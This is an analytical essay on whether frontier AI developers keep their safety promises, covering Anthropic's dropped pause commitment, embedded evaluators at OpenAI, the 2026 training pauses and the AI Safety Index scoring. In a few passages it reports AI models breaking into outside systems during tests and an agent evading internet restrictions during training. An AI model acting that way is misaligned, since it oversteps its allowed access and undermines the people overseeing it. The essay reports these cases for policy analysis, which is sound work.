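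OpenAI has put more direct pressure on critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. One subpoena went to Calvin, who worked for the advocacy group Encode, and asked for his private messages about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate people. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. That could justify questions about Encode's donors, but it is hard to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. One of OpenAI's senior staff said publicly that this didn't seem great.

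### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people think Anthropic's warnings are a way of gaining power. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because established companies benefit from rules that keep new competitors out and have more reason than anyone else to lobby for those rules.

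Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation a month later. Anthropic had reported that Chinese hackers were using Claude in cyberattacks, and a senator had responded by demanding regulation. LeCun told the senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

Amodei replied to Sacks by pointing to SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sells to tens of thousands of them. The threshold is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes small competitors. Anthropic's warnings also look like an odd way to win favour, since the government they were supposed to influence tried to drive the company out of federal business. Many people who give the same warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,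 have no AI developer to protect.

Sacks and Bullock can't both be right about what Anthropic wants. Sacks thinks it is trying to get the industry heavily regulated, while Bullock thinks it wants as little oversight as possible. The laws Anthropic has supported apply mainly to companies of its own size, so it doesn't seem to want light rules for itself and heavy ones for everyone else.

The charge is stronger against particular policies than against the warnings in general. Anthropic wants stricter controls on selling chips to China and on distillation, and both would hold back its competitors. These policies have serious safety arguments behind them, but supporting them doesn't show self-sacrifice. LeCun's worry about open models is reasonable too. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their models is easy for Anthropic, which runs Claude on computers it controls or rents, but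 Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The rule might be justified because nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but it would still favour companies that keep their models closed.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the same kind of objection to Amodei's November principles. He said that rules only rich developers can follow let them shut out competitors, and that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have the power to turn it off (Freedom Bunker). Anthropic's draft bill did try to restrain those officials, and safety advocates criticised it for doing so.

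A shortage of auditors may hold back new competitors more than legal work does. If only three firms are qualified to assess a model and each has a nine-month waiting list, amuse argues, the shortage works like a ban. The FRONTIER Act requires these licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so a start-up wouldn't need one for years. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough assessors and whether anything is keeping new ones out.

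## Promises, costly choices and outside checks

Most of what the public knows about a frontier developer will keep coming from the developer itself until Congress creates licensed assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much its research lowers the risk of catastrophe, or by how many months the company has sped up the AI race. Outsiders can more easily check whether it kept its promises, so many judge it by that.

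This is a reasonable substitute, because much of the case for a careful developer depends on what it will do later. Someone may support Anthropic, for example, because they expect it to stop at a dangerous moment. The best available evidence for that is probably how it behaved the last time caution required a sacrifice. But a company can keep every promise by promising very little, and even a perfectly reliable company can be bad for the world.

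### Statements, promises and sacrifices

A statement that safety comes first is weak evidence, because careless companies have as much reason to make it as careful ones. A promise is slightly better evidence, even if the company can revise it, because outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct and dropping it is embarrassing. But outsiders learn little from a promise until the company has to give something up to keep it.

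A costly choice gives up revenue, lead time or political favour. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were hurrying to release their own models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

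That counts in Amodei's favour, though a few days is a small sacrifice. Outsiders also couldn't have confirmed it themselves, because only people inside Anthropic knew about the warning and the original date.

An example with invented numbers shows why verification matters. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 95 percent of the careful ones and 90 percent of the careless ones say that safety comes first. A developer that says so has a 51 percent chance of being careful. Now suppose 60 percent of careful developers would delay a profitable model because of a safety concern, and 15 percent of careless ones would delay it for some other reason. If you can confirm that a developer delayed its model, it has an 80 percent chance of being careful. If you can't, and another 30 percent of careless developers would falsely claim a delay, a developer that claims one has only a 57 percent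 chance of being careful.

Even in the verified case, 20 percent of the developers that delayed a model are careless. An inspector can confirm that a training run stopped, but the company may have stopped it because its chips arrived late.

### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. A model at level 2 might explain how to make a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Anthropic would have to protect a level 3 model better against theft and block its dangerous answers. If it couldn't do that straight away, it would have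 to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

The policy affected what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company applied the level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But Anthropic had also been loosening the policy, and in February 2026 it adopted version 3, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

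Anthropic now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it sets and grades itself. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it will continue to develop and deploy its models. The reports go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and outsiders can review them.

Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who is now chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world isn't safer if one company pauses while the others continue at full speed. The two careful companies in the earlier example reasoned the same way, which is how they became trapped.

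In Tech Trenches' essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a software engineer who had recommended Anthropic to others grants that Kaplan's logic is sound. He finds that more worrying, because nobody had to lie or act in bad faith for the promise to disappear once it became a disadvantage. He notes that the promise existed when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion, though he doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.

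The critics are right that this was foreseeable. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when rivals don't pause. If the company always thought pausing alone would be pointless, it should have written that condition into the first version. People who joined or invested because of the promise would then have known how little it guaranteed.

But some revision was inevitable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He thought that maturing the science first could take decades. He advised critics to worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually answer the open questions. (Karnofsky is married to Daniela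 Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company soon after he wrote this.)

His argument supports changes that come from learning more about the risks. If Anthropic had found that one of its tests for biological weapons was useless, it should have dropped the test. But Kaplan's main reason was what competitors were doing, which didn't make Anthropic's own models less dangerous.

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The engineer calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because he thinks at least one of them never will. He may be too pessimistic, and a conditional offer is better than none. But before anyone can accept it, Anthropic needs to name the rivals, say what they would have to do, and explain how each developer would check the others.

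### Promises by other developers

In summer 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but the changes to the companies' frameworks are public.

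OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that whether it used its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every developer makes its caution depend on its least careful rival, one company's lapse can lead all the others to relax their safeguards.

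OpenAI's best-known broken promise was about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

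OpenAI's promise was unusually specific, since it named a fraction of the company's computing power and a time period. But OpenAI never published how much computing power it had or how much the team received, so outsiders could only learn from leaks that something had gone wrong.

The most systematic study of kept and broken promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models before release, protect model weights, and report what their models can and can't do. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

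OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the company hadn't published evidence of protecting its weights, not that it left them unprotected, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores therefore measure how well outsiders can check the promises, which is useful but different from whether the companies kept them. OpenAI, for example, came first even though in the same period it had let down its own superalignment team on a pledge that wasn't one of the eight.

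### Samin's argument about goodwill

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued in late 2025 that people shouldn't trust Anthropic unless it changed its governance. He accepted that many of its staff want to do good, but complained that nothing outside the leaders' own judgement would make them act on those values when doing so required sacrifices.

Anthropic may once have promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Amodei believing that it had. The writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from a conversation in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but release only the second-best ones. Samin says another early investor had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as setting a new standard.

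Some employees replied, in a conversation that another critic recorded, that this had never been an explicit commitment, only what the company was trying to do at the time. They could be right, and Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners heard as a promise. But if so, three people all heard a stronger assurance than he gave, and he was raising money from two of them. Either way, this is a reason to ask Anthropic for its promises in writing.

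Written promises didn't satisfy Samin either. He lists several that Anthropic quietly removed from the RSP before version 3, including one to plan for a pause and one to define the next safety level before training models at the current one. In 2023 Anthropic also said it would act as if AI might be very hard to make safe, until it had good evidence otherwise. Samin couldn't find out what evidence would persuade its leaders that AI is that hard to make safe, or what they would do then.

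Samin also doubted that anyone could overrule Anthropic's leaders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors, but he thought it might lack the power to have the chief executive fired, depending on an agreement with investors that Anthropic hasn't published. One director the trust appointed was Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Samin found no sign that Hastings cared much about catastrophic risk.

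On governance, Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can, over time, appoint a majority of the board. That is more independence than most companies allow. Its value depends on whether the trustees would use their power against Amodei, and as far as outsiders know, they have never had to.

Others defend the leaders' motives. Albergotti, who has spent years listening to companies' claims about themselves, judged in 2025 that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern about AI. Samin could agree and still point out that the company dropped its promise to pause, however sincere Kaplan may have been when he explained why it had to.

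A company that has repeatedly made sacrifices for safety is more likely to make the next one, so Samin goes too far if he means that goodwill earns no trust at all. But the decision that matters most is whether to stop when the company could lose its lead and most of its value by stopping. That would be a far larger sacrifice than any it has made so far, so its past sacrifices are weaker evidence of what it would do. It therefore makes sense to want someone else to have the power to make that decision.

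### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt the company. Mowshowitz reprinted the list with Amodei's reply.

Four of Calvin's items were about speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was using much of that power to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development work. Two were about rules, namely version 3 of the RSP and the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53. The other three were a misleading letter to Congress, the comment about not being able to do safety from second place, and the draft bill.

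Amodei answered with a list of actions that he said were good for safety and had hurt Anthropic commercially. Besides SB 53 and the dispute with the defence department, he named the company's strict biological safeguards, its delay of its Mythos-class models, its support for chip export controls, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its long risk reports, and his own call for the government to be able to block models. He thought these actions far outweighed Calvin's examples.

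The letter to Congress is the simplest of Calvin's items to judge. Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic told Congress that this was best understood as a result of the configuration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later withdrew the claim. The explanation made its product look safer than the evidence justified, to the people deciding whether to regulate it. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the "second place" comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility. Mowshowitz got the impression that Amodei didn't think this was clearly too many errors, since a company that never makes mistakes is probably too cautious.

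Amodei conceded less about the compliance framework. Calvin objected that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model before releasing it. Many of the worst risks could arise during that period, especially if the model is helping to build its successor. Amodei defended both the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. A company needs some flexibility, because nobody knows what next year's models will do. But Anthropic benefits from that flexibility, and the public has to trust the company to use it well, so an outsider should count both documents against Anthropic's reliability even if each change was sensible.

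The use of AI to speed up AI research is the most important of the nine items, and the hardest for Amodei to answer. He called the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his September call to pace the frontier. That clears him of hypocrisy for what Anthropic did before September, but not of contributing to the danger. Anthropic also finished training another internal model in September or October. The 14-day rule he announced in November is at least a response to this criticism.

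The biological safeguards are the most convincing item on Amodei's own list. Anthropic blocks so many questions about biology that scientists joke about it, and some competitors advertise that their models are more permissive. Any biologist can confirm the difference by asking Claude and a rival the same questions. Anthropic probably also wants to avoid the lawsuits and public anger that would follow if someone used Claude to make a weapon, but its rivals have the same reason and apparently block less. Amodei didn't say how much revenue Anthropic loses this way, but the loss is probably modest for a company that earns so much from programmers.

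Withholding the Mythos-class models from February to June was a much larger sacrifice. Outsiders could see that most customers didn't have the models, although they had to take Anthropic's word for when it first had them. But releasing a powerful hacking tool before its safeguards were ready would have angered the government and customers, so some of the restraint was self-interest. Anthropic also carried out the restriction poorly in one respect. Tech Trenches recounts that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

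Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through other countries, is harder to count as a sacrifice for safety. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant business and is still the only frontier developer to do this, but the policy also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude and fits the government's general view of China. He says such copying isn't a major commercial threat. Even if he's right, whether the policy makes the world safer depends on how much you fear a Chinese lead, and Calvin and Amodei could reasonably disagree about that.

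Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety. It doesn't show that these acts outweigh those on Calvin's list, because the two lists measure different things. A company could block every dangerous question about biology, at real expense, and still do more than anyone to hasten the arrival of AI that builds itself.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release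 in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called a delay of at least six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

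Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

| Restraint | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't come out, but they couldn't see the test results |
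| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Nothing directly, though it had also disclosed a delay to investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Nothing |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | A later release, but not the reason for it |

A cloud provider might notice if a developer's chips were idle. But the developer would probably use them for something else, and the provider couldn't easily tell one kind of training from another.

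Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic in particular. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the registration document for its share listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The engineer thinks the company presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership after it. He does believe Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in that document could get it into legal trouble. That legal risk is an indirect form of verification, and it will apply to OpenAI too if it lists its shares.

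The 14-day rule has no equivalent support. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. The engineer found no mention in Amodei's essay of anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of who used the model.

He also argues that investors didn't see the delay as a sacrifice, because the shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. He admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors might also like a delay that makes a disaster or a harsh law less likely, even if it reduces Anthropic's lead.

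OpenAI's restraint is ambiguous in a different way, because its pauses came after its own agents had broken into other people's systems. It was partly containing a problem it had caused, and a careless company might have done the same under that much scrutiny. Shelving a flagship model is a bigger and more visible sacrifice than the pauses, and Anthropic kept releasing models during its own delay, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. I wouldn't conclude from this evidence alone that either company is more restrained. Zuckerberg's example deserves the least weight, because he gave few details and used it to argue against slowing down.

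### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions through direct observation. Amodei proposed in September that they verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment throughout training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

OpenAI, which had promised evaluators "employee-like access", announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

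| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can freely interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
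| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted before publication. But Transluce takes no payment, can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

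Apollo Research won similar rights to explain its limits, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her manager had switched off a monitor, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

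Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

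This is a fair defence of a pilot, but not of the promise. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised so much. Nobody had a good answer, he wrote. OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. They have a grievance, but they also know how OpenAI treats such collaborations. Its remaining staff may now be more nervous about talking to assessors.

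Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. His most important criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. They will mostly study models. An assessor with access to the records of what OpenAI's computers were doing could have confirmed the pauses in August and September, but none of the announced assignments includes reading those records.

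The work is difficult even with good access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, from another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident. This arrangement was still more independent than an earlier one, in which METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

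OpenAI's new assessors have had little time to report anything. Transluce was due to begin in early December, and Apollo's four-month term runs until about March 2027.

The most revealing outside work so far took place at Anthropic, although Sam McCandlish, now its responsible scaling officer, says this work is separate from the company's embedded evaluators. It began with a weaker kind of check, METR's review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from AI that automates research. In May, METR decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. For the review, METR saw a draft of an internal assessment and got answers to more than two dozen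 questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic then let METR look much more closely. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's researchers analysed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that workers with access to the best internal model guessed it made them about 12 times as productive, though such guesses have the same problems as the earlier survey.

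This was an unwelcome finding for a company that was about to list its shares and had just asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic let METR publish it anyway, which is some of the better evidence in its favour. But Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. McCandlish said publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. He accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

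Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern. But the redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge Anthropic against its own rules. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who read the report alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but wasn't giving its official conclusion. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, outsiders will have to decide who is right without seeing some of the most important evidence.

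## Checklists and scorecards for AI developers

Two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic's delays, redactions and dropped promises and still disagree about whether the company is responsible, because one gives more weight to its published research and the other to its speed. They would be more likely to agree if they chose their criteria before looking at the company.

Some people judge AI developers against a list of necessary conditions, so a developer that fails one condition fails overall, however well it does on the rest. Others use a weighted score, which lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one in another.

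### Tyre's and Stein-Perlman's lists

In his 2026 post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, Eli Tyre thinks a proper science of AI should be able to trace a model's habits to particular parts of its training. His example is that most AI models answer "octopus" when asked for their favourite animal in one word. Researchers should then be able to do the same for a model's willingness to lie or to resist being shut down. The research needs many training runs, so it might need a company that can afford them. That made him more sympathetic to the idea of a company like Anthropic, though he weakly guesses that models no more capable than GPT-4 could teach us most of what we want to know.

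He then listed what a developer would have to do to win his support. It would seriously prepare to pause. Its executives would say in most interviews, and in nearly all their testimony to governments, that superintelligence might destroy the world and that they don't know how to build it safely. They would add that if this is still true when superintelligence is near, they will ask for a global pause. New employees would learn in their first days that the company expects to stop eventually, and that their shares might then lose most of their value.

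Tyre wants the decision to pause to rest with people who own no shares in the company, understand the risks and have the technical knowledge to judge them. The company should keep publishing its current thinking on how to recognise dangerous capabilities, without having to treat it as binding. It should also have:

- a reputation for honesty and for keeping its commitments, though it may have trade secrets
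- a good record of releasing models safely and correcting its mistakes
- security that can stop other companies and countries from stealing its research or its models
- consistently good, though not perfect, judgement.

Tyre deliberately did not make it a condition that developers promise to stop now if every other leading developer agreed to stop. Anthropic has made a conditional offer of that kind, but Amodei argues against a pause, whereas Tyre wants executives to keep telling the public that they will probably need one. Tyre said he wasn't rating any real company, but one reader did, and guessed that all the companies fail every condition, though Anthropic could argue for partial credit on a few.

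Another reader wanted to add that a paused company should be able to put more than half of its computing power into safety. Tyre liked the idea but wouldn't make it a condition of his support, because people inside the company would know much more than he does about how to use a pause.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who complained about OpenAI's answer to the senators, published a more technical list in 2024. He chose actions he thought a responsible company should take even if no rival did, because the gain in safety would be worth the loss in competitiveness. He called the list incomplete and was unsure about some items.

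His security condition is that companies should be able to protect their models against the most determined attacks by the most capable governments before AI can massively speed up AI research, which he thought could happen as early as 2027. They don't have to work under such security straight away, because it is very expensive, but they should be able to switch to it quickly. As a rough guide, the switch should take about three months, cost no more than $10 billion plus $10 billion a year, and slow research by no more than 75 percent.

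Stein-Perlman also says that by the time AI can triple the pace of AI research, outside auditors should see a company's risk assessments and release plans and publish their own estimate of the overall risk. A threefold speed-up was the top of METR's range for Anthropic in November, so this condition may apply soon if it doesn't already.

| Subject | Tyre | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Can stop rivals and countries from stealing models | Can switch to extreme security within months |
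| Releasing models | A good record, including owning up to mistakes | Tests and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Models that might work against their controls | No separate condition | Tests for this, and controls on models used inside the company |
| Checks on big decisions | A competent body with no shares in the company | Auditors who publish their own risk estimate |
| Stopping | Prepares staff and the public for a pause | Plans to persuade the US government to hold back superintelligence for a while |
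| Speaking about danger | Executives warn of it constantly | Leaders state the worst plausible outcome and its probability; staff can speak freely |
| Lawmakers | Promises to ask for a global pause if needed | Informs them and doesn't obstruct good policy |
| Safety research | No duty to share it | Shares it with rivals and helps outside researchers |

The lists all include security, careful release, honesty about the danger, and a check by people who don't profit from going ahead. The rows on security, releases, controls and big decisions concern the company's own models. The rows on lawmakers and shared research concern its influence on others, as does the row on public warnings, mostly. A pause concerns both, because it limits the company's own models but does much more good if the company helps get its rivals to pause too.

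In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's list, someone argued that a company that knows it is reliable sees no need to disclose what its rivals keep secret, so we should be more sympathetic when a company that seems responsible refuses a burdensome kind of transparency. But outsiders judge whether a company seems responsible largely by what it discloses. If they accepted this argument, a company with a good reputation could protect it by disclosing less.

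Lists like Tyre's are hard to satisfy. A company with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of his seven conditions would have only a 21 percent chance of meeting all of them. A list also treats a company that narrowly misses one condition much like a company that ignores them all, which makes it a poor guide for someone choosing between two employers.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

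- Risk assessment: how well a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities.
- Current harms: how its models do on safety benchmarks, and what harm they have already done.
- Safety frameworks: how its published policy identifies and handles risks.
- Existential safety: whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance and accountability: its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
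- Information sharing: what it tells the public and governments, and how it behaves on policy.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, but also from journalism and benchmark results. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, and the other four didn't.

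Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, against absolute standards rather than against each other. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

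| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
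| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the grades. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm, on the models covered. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI failed on current harms partly because of reports that people used its model Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

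One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for existential safety "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the industry for relying on interpretability, arguing that detecting a problem inside a model doesn't prevent it.

### Averages and weakest domains

The institute converts letter grades to numbers as many American universities do, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six grades become 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

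The difference probably comes from rounding. The institute seems to average exact domain scores and round them to letters only for display. Every overall letter in the table is consistent with always rounding down, so averaging the letters gives a result that is too low.

Rounding also explains why OpenAI has a C. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. Its score has since fallen by only 0.03, to 2.28, but a C+ requires 2.3. (The July text still calls it a C+ in one place.) If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, OpenAI would have a C+, Anthropic would have a B-, and Mistral would be the only company to fail. So neither a change of one letter nor the headline that three companies failed means much.

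Whether the domains are averaged or combined in another way affects the grades much more than rounding does. If a company's weakest domain decided its grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail. All nine companies get their lowest grade, or one of their lowest, in existential safety.

In an average, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, and the institute's average gives all six domains equal weight. This is reasonable if the domains protect people from harms of similar size. But it seems odd that Anthropic can make up for its weak plan for controlling superintelligence by publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. The net-benefit test also lets good conduct offset bad.

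Grading a company by its weakest domain is closer to setting a limit on risk. It assumes that one serious failure is enough for a catastrophe, whatever else the company does well. That assumption doesn't always hold, because AI safeguards can sometimes back each other up. A company with a poor plan for controlling superintelligence might still avoid disaster if a well-protected whistleblower raised the alarm in time.

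The weakest-domain rule also makes a developer's result depend on a single grade, which only some of the reviewers may have given. It puts Meta level with Mistral, and Meta could greatly improve its governance without raising its result. Adding a pass mark turns the rule into a list of necessary conditions again, with the same difficulty in distinguishing near misses from disasters.

One compromise is to count existential safety for half of the total and divide the rest equally among the other domains. Someone who mainly fears extinction might prefer this to either of the simpler rules. Based on the letter grades, Anthropic would score 2.05 and OpenAI 1.78, so Anthropic would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 0.45 points to 0.27.

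### Twelve frameworks and a hundred disclosures

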